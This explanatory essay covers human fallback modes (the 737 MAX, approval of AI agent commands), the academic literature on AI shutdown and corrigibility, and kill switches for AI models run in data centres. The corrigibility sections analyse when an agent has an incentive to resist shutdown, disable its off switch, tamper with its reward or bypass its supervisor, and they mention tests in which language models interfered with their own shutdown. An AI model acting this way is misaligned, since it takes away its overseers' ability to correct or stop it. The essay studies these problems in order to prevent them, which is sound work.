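The comparison deserves some caution because the company was justifying a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The announcement also omits the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous one. Even allowing for these objections, it is hard to defend a human check that missed six out of seven clearly dangerous commands.

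Users are less passive about larger decisions. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they do appear to read it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may have approved nothing for hours, and must now judge the commands that the classifier rated most suspicious.

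### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had an automatic function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS lowered it by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

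Two cut-out switches beside the throttles let the pilots disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. This disabled MCAS, but it also disabled the thumb switches with which pilots normally adjust the stabiliser. The aircraft was then in a human-only mode for this one function, and the pilots had to move the stabiliser by hand, using a cockpit wheel connected to it by cables.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin the right response within about four seconds. It expected them to treat it as a "runaway stabiliser" and follow a memorised procedure that included the cut-out switches. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

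The crews on the accident flights also faced a more confusing situation than the one Boeing had tested. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation had left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crews got warnings about airspeed and altitude. MCAS also paused when a pilot used the thumb switches and started again five seconds later, so it did not look like a continuous runaway. Before the first crash, Boeing's flight manuals did not describe MCAS.

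The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault a day earlier. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The next day's crew did not use them, and the captain instead countered MCAS more than 20 times with his thumb switches. He then handed control to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the sea soon afterwards.

The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and used the switches less than a minute after it first activated. By then the stabiliser was already tilted well towards nose-down, and the engines were still at take-off power. The force of the air on a stabiliser grows with the square of the speed, so it is about twice as great at 340 knots as at 240. The pilots were also pulling back on the control column to keep the nose up, which made the wheel harder to turn. The first officer reported that he could not adjust the stabiliser by hand. A little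 over a minute later, the crew apparently restored electric power, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

The crew could have made the wheel easier to turn by reducing thrust early, and US investigators later objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance. But four seconds left very little room for ordinary human error. The cut-out worked as its designers intended, but it only took the aircraft out of MCAS's control. The pilots still had to undo what MCAS had done, using a wheel they could hardly move.

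Before the MAX flew again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. US regulators also required simulator training for pilots.

### Do the remedies work?

Regular manual practice addresses the loss of skill most directly. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulators where that was impossible. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Those operators were probably better prepared for a takeover than most. But operators can't practice for faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. Pilots also can't learn to handle the heavy trim wheel of a fast-moving 737 on a simulator that doesn't reproduce it.

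Many cars now monitor the driver's attention with a camera or by checking for hands on the wheel. This can catch a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone, but it can miss one who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. Bainbridge described an older version of the problem in plants that made operators write down readings to keep them attentive. The operators wrote down the numbers without noticing what they were. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, defends the proposition that human operators only continue to feel responsible if they keep perceiving the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a smooth and comfortable system reduces the attention its monitor is meant to check. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers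 to avoid so much automation that the user becomes bored.

A longer warning gives people time to understand the situation before they take over. In the driving experiments, people with more time took over 1.35 seconds later on average. They may have used that time to prepare, since drivers who can wait tend to check their mirrors and adjust their posture first. According to a review of eleven studies, longer warnings also improve the quality of the takeover, and less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) credits the finding about quality to a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which summarises the review but itself measured only takeover time. A longer warning also requires the automation to anticipate its own failure. At 30 metres per second, ten seconds' notice means detecting the problem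 300 metres ahead, and if a sensor fails without any sign, the driver gets no warning.

Alarms help if they are few and point to the fault. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators, much as simultaneous warnings did in the 737 MAX. She also noted that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AI agents could similarly ask about a few consequential actions instead of every command. But rare requests give people less practice. Somebody also has to decide which actions are consequential, and if a classifier does that, the user depends on the classifier.

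The strongest remedy is a system that can reach a safe state without help. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. The UN rules for driverless cars similarly require a car to bring itself to a safe state if its human fallback does not respond. This gives people minutes instead of seconds to act, but they are still needed, as the robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's intersections showed.

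### When is a human-only mode a real fallback?

A human-only mode works as a fallback if the machine can wait while somebody gets ready, and if that person can then do the job with whatever equipment still works. For example, a warehouse robot that gets stuck can stand in the aisle for ten minutes while a trained worker comes over and drives it away with a hand-held pendant.

A human-only mode that works for one robot may not work for a whole warehouse. If 200 robots lose their navigation software and only two workers on the shift know how to use the pendant, they can operate only two robots at a time. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants when more than 800 of its cars entered San Francisco's blackout area. Even if the cars had allowed remote driving and every assistant had been free, the assistants could have driven fewer than one car in eleven at a time.

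Speed can also make a fallback unusable in practice. A car that requires a distracted driver to take over in two seconds technically has a manual mode, but many drivers will not be in control before the car reaches the hazard. The 737's trim wheel was a usable fallback at moderate speed with the stabiliser near its normal position, but it was barely usable in the conditions the Ethiopian crew faced.

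An operator can test this by switching to the human-only mode on an ordinary day, with whoever is on duty, and seeing how much of the work gets done. This is fairly easy in a warehouse, and for aircraft a good simulator can be used instead. Funding the human-only mode may be harder than testing it. Companies often automate to save on staff and training, and to keep the mode working they have to continue paying for some of both, even though they may never need it.

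## Will a learning system allow itself to be switched off?

A takeover or a human-only mode works only if the machine gives up control when a person asks for it. An ordinary machine does so unless a part breaks or a link fails. A system that chooses its actions to reach a goal might not, because keeping control could help it reach the goal. Most research on this problem is mathematical and concerns an "agent", meaning anything that chooses actions according to an objective. The agent has an "incentive" to do something if doing it raises the expected score on that objective. Neither word implies feelings.

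A system is "corrigible" if it does not resist when the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who also wanted active cooperation. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), their corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to keep the company from firing them, perhaps through legal technicalities.

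### The incentive argument

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask how easy that would be. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine would have a reason to resist without being programmed to, because staying in operation is a means to almost any end. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some people had argued instead that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself.

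A warehouse robot might be built to maximize the number of racks it delivers in a shift. If it delivers ten an hour and a supervisor stops it with five hours left, it delivers 50 fewer racks. An action that keeps the stop from working would therefore score up to 50 higher than allowing the stop, provided the robot has such an action available and correctly predicts its effect. The same reasoning applies to objectives such as clean floors or satisfied customers, but not to every objective. For example, a robot built to use as little electricity as possible would score best when switched off.

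The argument assumes that the system can represent the possibility of a shutdown and its consequences. A chess program whose model contains only the board cannot plan to protect its power supply. The argument also assumes that the system has some action that affects the stop, and that it gives weight to what happens after the stop would have occurred. A robot that scores only its current trip loses very little when somebody switches it off at the end of that trip.

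For a system to resist shutdown, its objective must also give too little weight to the wishes of the person at the button. Thorstad challenges this assumption most strongly. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these can outweigh the benefits of staying on. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found, but drops it when told to. An urgent shutdown request is also evidence that something may be badly wrong, and a catastrophe would set back most goals the system might have. So even if survival is useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent would resist shutdown in the situations that matter most.

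This seems logically right. But obedient dogs have been bred for generations and trained for months, and the disagreement is largely about whether training will work as well on AI systems.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make precise the worry that a trained system will avoid being shut down. They consider all the reward functions that would have led to ideal behaviour in training and assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any of them. The system then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or go to places it can keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those places produces another function that fits the training just as well. This new function makes staying on the best choice, provided the system gives enough weight to future rewards. With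 nine such places, each original function has nine swapped versions, so shutting down would be best in at most about one case in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. It would imply that a person who had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino snake if they had never seen one before. Trained systems generalise, although imperfectly, from one case to similar ones, so a system that had often complied with shutdown requests would probably comply with an unfamiliar one. The theorem is therefore better evidence about systems whose training included little or nothing about shutdown.

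Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Researchers dispute whether the cause was something like self-preservation or merely unclear instructions.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considers an action that has some value U for a human. The human knows U, or at least acts as if she does. The robot does not know U, but its objective is to produce as much value for her as possible.

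The robot can carry out the action without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, for an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't defer must choose between acting and switching off using only its average estimate of U, so the most it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than the average of either. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

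Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human prevents the loss.

The robot benefits from the off switch because the human's choice gives it information about the value of its action. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whatever the action was worth, waiting for lightning would never be better than choosing the better of acting immediately and switching itself off. The robot also has no incentive to switch itself off, since deferring to the human keeps the good outcomes available.

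The robot in the game waits only because the human's judgement improves the result, not because it is programmed to obey.

### Confident systems and fallible people

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 7(1 − e), and allows a bad one with probability e, which contributes −6e. Deferring is then worth 7 − 13e, while acting is worth 1. Deferring is better as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 percent, so a robot this unsure should defer to almost anyone who chooses better than chance.

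If the robot is 98 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2e. The robot should now defer only if the human errs less than about 4 percent of the time.

| | 70% sure | 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 9.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 7 | 9.8 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 7 − 13e | 9.8 − 10.2e |
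| Deferring is best if e is below | about 0.46 | about 0.04 |

As a system becomes more confident about what people want, it takes less human error to remove its incentive to defer, so better AI may not be easier to supervise. In experiments on takeover and approval, supervisors often erred far more than 4 percent of the time.

The kind of error a supervisor makes also matters. In the 70 percent case, deferring to a supervisor who misses 86 percent of the bad actions but never stops a good one is still worth about 1.8, compared with 1 for acting without deferring. The robot gains by bypassing a supervisor only if the supervisor stops good actions. A supervisor who approves everything gives the robot no reason to bypass them, but also provides no protection.

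Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes not defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. The robot's incentive to defer therefore depends on its judgment of the person pressing the button, whereas an emergency stop as ISO defines it overrides every other function regardless of that judgment.

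A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this gave the robot a stronger incentive to defer but made it less useful, because it chose worse actions to propose. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence.

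Their calculations with fallible humans assume that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics, though someone still has to estimate them for real people.

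The case for deferring also assumes that asking the human loses no time. If the delay from each question reduces the value of deferring by 0.5, deferring to a perfect human falls to 9.3 in the 98 percent case, and acting, at 9.4, becomes the better choice. Such delays would be ordinary in a warehouse. If the robot can learn about U in some other way, it might do best to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention.

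Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more general reasons why an agent might not defer. First, it might not value learning. The proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, for which free information never hurts on average. Under some other decision rules, such as ones that give extra weight to the worst outcome, refusing free information can make sense. Second, even an agent that values learning might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

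*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a mathematical example of that second difficulty. Suppose an assistant tries to infer a person's goal from their actions. If every action that is best for the true goal is also best for some other goal, the assistant can't become certain of the true one, however carefully the person acts. For example, suppose two goals seem equally likely at first. The true goal has one best action, and the other goal has three, including that one. When the person takes the shared action, the assistant's belief in the true goal rises from 50 percent to at most 75 percent. The remaining doubt could matter a great deal if the two goals call for different responses to a stop.

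### A mistake in the objective

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. The game allows the robot to be uncertain, but its beliefs must not rule out the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake.

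In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the human's values and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a typo in its code, a plus sign instead of the minus, so it computes the value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are larger than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human tells it.

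In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in those cases, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 from the game, so no strategy gives her a positive expected result. Letting her order a shutdown after the robot starts the risky course doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates a higher expected value for ignoring the order. The robot's uncertainty about θ doesn't help either, because its error is in how it uses θ.

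The result changes if the programmer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then tell the robot to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations where the shutdown order would take effect, a faulty one has an incentive to do so, and the expected result is negative again.

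Even if testing would catch a reversed sign in the off-switch game, Carey argues that wrong initial beliefs or a wrong discount rate can cause similar trouble, and that some errors would pass a test. He considers a robot that first follows orders and checks whether it can predict them. If it treats a good action and a bad one as the same, its predictions will be perfect, and once it starts acting by itself it may take the bad one every time.

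Carey's objection is hard to answer because people need a shutdown button mainly when something else has already failed. A system that defers only if its objective, beliefs and categories are free of serious errors is most likely to ignore the button in those cases. Engineers keep emergency stops independent of the controller for the same reason.

### When the system knows things the person doesn't

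An agent may do better by not deferring to a human, even when the human is perfectly rational and there are no programming errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game about deleting files, in which each side knows something the other does not.

A person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job, which is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

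| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. With version 1.0 she should refuse, because +3 and −5 average −1. With version 2.0 she should agree, because −1 and +5 average 2. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

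The best plan is for the assistant to run old code immediately and ask only about new code. The person agrees if she has version 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant runs the code without asking her half the time, and she is better off on average.

Part of the gain comes from her knowing that the assistant asks only about new code, so when it asks, she can now infer that the code is new. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait for her decision. She would run the code only when it matched her computer, for an expected result of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers.

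An interface that partly improves what the supervisor can see may weaken the assistant's incentive to defer. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, and the expected result rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, as can adding a single message to a limited vocabulary.

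Garber and colleagues argue that people may object to bypassing even when the payoffs show them better off, because the payoffs may leave out some of what they care about. A person might accept a slightly worse average in exchange for deciding what runs on her computer, and the payoff table does not include that preference. They also say that how often examples like theirs occur in practice is an open question. The game lasts a single round and was built to make a point, so it shows that information gaps can create an incentive to avoid shutdown, not that they usually do.

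### Compensating the system for a stop

The off-switch game relies on the agent's uncertainty. Stuart Armstrong proposed a different approach, utility indifference, in 2010, and Soares and colleagues developed it in 2015. The designer changes the objective so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone stops it.

Suppose a robot expects 10 more points if it keeps working and none if someone stops it. If the designer adds a rule that gives the robot 10 points when it is stopped, it gains nothing by preventing a stop or by causing one. The compensation has to match what the robot expects to lose. A fixed reward of 100 points for being off would make this robot shut itself down as soon as it could, which would make it useless.

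An indifferent agent has no reason to protect its stop-button. Carey gives two nearly identical games. In one, the robot would be slightly worse off if it avoided the place where the button works, so it stays there and the human can stop it. In the other, the robot can reuse the button's parts or computing power and is slightly better off avoiding that place, so it does, and the human can no longer stop it. A designer can't count on avoiding that place always leaving the robot worse off. The same weakness extends to other agents that the system creates, which might have no button.

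If the designer calculates the compensation earlier, so that the robot is also indifferent about whether it reaches the button, the robot's objective often doesn't determine what it should do, because its options are exactly tied. The designer could have it ask a person whenever there is a tie, but then it would ask whenever it could affect its own shutdown, and Carey points out that this defeats the purpose of an autonomous system.

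Utility indifference also doesn't account for why a supervisor might stop a robot. A fully compensated robot has no more reason to reconsider its plan after a supervisor presses the button than after a power cut. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot infers from the press that its action was probably bad.

### Learning as though the stops had not happened

A system that learns from experience can become biased against being stopped without planning to avoid it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half of the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted it to fetch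 boxes and never meant the rescues to be part of the task.

A learning system is "interruptible" if being stopped does not distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires the system to eventually behave as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption, such as a command to stand still, as temporarily overriding the system's own choices, and ask which learning methods are unaffected by it.

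The answer depends on a detail of how the system learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Both keep a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a new one, which consists of the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the next situation s′:

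- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available next.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the system actually takes next.

Suppose the robot's best next action is worth 10, but a person presses the button and the robot stands still, which is worth 0. Q-learning still uses 10 in its update, because it takes the value of the best available action even if the robot did something else, while Sarsa uses the 0 from what the robot actually did. After many interruptions, Sarsa's table contains low values for places where people tend to press the button, and the robot starts to avoid them.

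Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to prove that Sarsa can learn to avoid interruptions. A system can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a place where it earns 1 per step but an operator can interrupt it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions occur at least half of the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. Q-learning learns the value of moving without interruptions, which is 2, so it keeps going to the place where the operator can stop it. A small change to Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, fixes the problem. When updating the table, it uses an action the system would have chosen itself instead of the one the interruption imposed.

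The proof assumes that the system keeps trying every action in every situation, as it must to learn properly. A stop that always worked could prevent this, so the guarantee allows the button to fail at random, less and less often as learning proceeds. For a highly idealised learner in the same paper, the chance that a press works after t steps is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so about 7 percent of presses would still fail after a million steps. Other schedules have lower failure rates, but any schedule of random failures conflicts with ISO's requirement that an emergency stop be available at all times. A designer could perhaps let the system explore in a simulator, where a failed stop harms nobody.

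Safe interruptibility prevents a system from learning through experience to avoid interruptions. It assumes that the designer has specified the reward correctly and that the interruption takes effect when it should. It doesn't show that a system which already understands the button, and can affect it, would leave it alone. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all learning methods can easily be made interruptible. They name policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of through a table of values, as an uncertain case.

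A robot has to take planned stops into account, whereas a safely interruptible system learns to ignore stops. If maintenance staff switch a robot off every night at two, it should not resist, but it should also not be halfway up a ramp with a load then.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest why such an agent is difficult to design.

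The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. If the agent prefers the outcome it expects without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers the outcome it expects after a press, it will press the button itself. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 0. If the chance of a press is 50 percent when the agent leaves the button alone and 10 percent when it interferes, leaving the button alone is worth 5 and interfering is worth 9.

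Thornley also shows that such agents will often interfere even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. A simple calculation illustrates why. If an agent earns 1 point a day and values a reward that comes k days later at γᵏ of its full amount, a shutdown tonight would make it lose γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 9 points, so the agent would sacrifice up to 9 points today to prevent the shutdown. With γ = 0.99 it would sacrifice up to 99. Making the agent short-sighted would weaken this incentive, but it would also remove the patience that people want in a system that manages a long project.

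Most of the first theorem's conditions are familiar principles of rational choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The more contentious condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects human wishes would care about the tampering too, at least after someone had asked it to shut down. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering reliably. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, which is about what training can achieve.

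Thornley's own solution concerns another part of the theorem. An agent has a reason to interfere with the button only if it prefers one outcome to the other. Making the agent indifferent removes that preference, but any small bonus for one outcome restores it. An agent that is indifferent between a short run with five coins and a long run with eight will prefer the long run if a ninth coin is added to it.

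Incomplete preferences are less sensitive to small incentives. Someone who can't say whether they would rather be a lawyer or a musician usually still has no preference if the law firm offers another ten dollars a year. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between runs of the same length, such as five coins over four in a ten-step run, but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent should have no reason to use resources to lengthen or shorten its run.

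Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents towards this in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button that lengthens the run. Thorstad describes the team's two measures. "Neutrality" is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible length of run. "Usefulness" compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

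Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness can hide a large loss. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that collects as many coins as it can will lengthen the game and take 100. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half of the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long game increases. Thorstad adds that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

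The proposal seems better suited to systems whose operators set their running time than to ones that have to keep themselves going. If a warehouse robot has to choose whether to recharge, giving no weight to how long it runs is a serious defect. This matters little if the warehouse sends the robot to the charger on a schedule, and its owner may be happy with that indifference.

### Keeping the switch separate

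*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the formal criteria for corrigibility that go back to Soares and colleagues across the whole class of problems it considers. The paper describes an agent that maximises its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The agent can shut down, which earns 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward, which permanently sets it to more than twice the highest normal value. An agent that maximises only the total therefore has a reason to prefer tampering.

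The theorem covers a class of problems, so it doesn't rule out a reward function that works in one particular warehouse. An obvious alternative is to give the agent several objectives in strict order of priority, with acceptance of shutdown above the task. But the agent will then give up any amount of useful work for the slightest improvement in its readiness to shut down. The designer also has to write the shutdown objective correctly, so Carey's concern about mistakes still applies.

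*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes its title from Geoffrey Hinton's idea that advanced AI should relate to people as a mother does to her child. It models the earlier stage in which such a machine would learn to care, and calculates a reward threshold for an incentive related to the one in the off-switch game. It keeps the off switch outside the function that represents care, and compares this with other approaches: safe interruptibility handles the switch in the learning rule, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in the game between human and robot, and corrigibility research in the utility function.

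All of those places are inside the system or in its model of people, where an error could also affect the switch. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers can verify rigorously. It would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the system, even if programmers had made large errors elsewhere. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and ideally a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

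Engineers have long known how to build the override itself, since a relay can cut power to the motors regardless of what the software does. A warehouse robot with wheels but no arms cannot reach its own relay, so any incentive to avoid being switched off hardly matters. Such incentives matter much more in a system that can write and run programs on the same computers that are supposed to stop it.

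## What does it take to shut down an AI model that runs in data centres?

A relay can stop a warehouse robot because the robot is one machine in one place. An AI model is a set of files containing the numbers, called weights, that training produced. A company runs the model by loading these files onto a group of chips, and it can run thousands of copies this way, each on its own group. If somebody switches off one group, software sends new requests to the remaining copies and often starts a replacement. Engineers built in this redundancy so that users wouldn't notice when a machine broke, and it has the same effect when somebody switches one off on purpose.

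### No single plug

Different companies may hold copies of the same model. A developer can run its model in rented data centres, let cloud companies sell access to it, and license it to firms that build it into their own products. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull". Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

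Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can take down the download page for such an "open-weight" model, but they can't recall the copies people already have, and they may not know who has them.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible measures by the level at which they act. It assigns each level one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a stop. An owner need not be the company that developed the model. The table applies this approach to six levels.

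| Level | Who controls it | What it stops | What else it disrupts | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The company selling access | One customer's use | That customer's legitimate work | New accounts, other providers |
| Software around the model | The firm running the agent or product | The agent's actions | Other users of the product | The same model in other software |
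| Model access | Whoever hosts the model | All use through that host | Every product that relies on it | Copies hosted elsewhere |
| Network | Cloud, data-centre and network operators | Traffic to and from chosen addresses | Anything sharing the connection | Programs that need no connection |
| Chip | The data-centre operator | Whatever runs on those chips | Other jobs on the same chips | Copies on other chips |
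| Data centre | The operator, or partly the power company | Everything in the building | All its other customers | Copies in other buildings |

### From the account to the power supply

Closing an account is a narrow and usually quick measure. Requests to a commercial model normally carry a key that identifies the customer, and the provider can start rejecting that key. Some products allow even narrower stops. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, Axios reports. The switch also blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

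A language model by itself only produces output such as text. A surrounding program, often called a "harness", turns that output into actions such as sending an email or running a command. Whoever runs the harness can stop an agent from acting without doing anything to the model. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises giving each agent workload its own identity, so that staff can revoke one agent's permissions and leave the others running.

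Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent stops, so somebody has to check whether it is pending or complete. The EU's kill functionality for algorithmic trading has the same limit.

If the trouble comes from many accounts or products, the host can withdraw the model from everyone. This works quickly on the host's own servers. A developer whose model also runs on a cloud company's servers may need that company to withdraw it there too.

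At the network level, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in guidance published in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may have to cut the link between agents and the infrastructure running their models. The harness may be on one company's servers and the model on another's. If the link between them is cut, the harness keeps running but gets no new decisions from the model. Any ordinary program the agent has already started elsewhere also keeps running.

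A data-centre operator can disconnect a chip today, but only if it knows which one. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid "operating license". Whoever issued the licences could then stop a chip without knowing where it was. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected that such proposals would raise chipmakers' costs and make buyers fear that the US government could shut down their computers unilaterally. The Indian Express (2026) reports that redesigning the chips could take years. Chips already in use would presumably not be covered.

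*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches alongside two more selective controls for data centres. One limits the connections between chips. Large models need many chips that exchange data quickly, so slow connections would hamper them without affecting small jobs. The other classifies workloads, which could let an operator stop one kind of work instead of everything on the chips.

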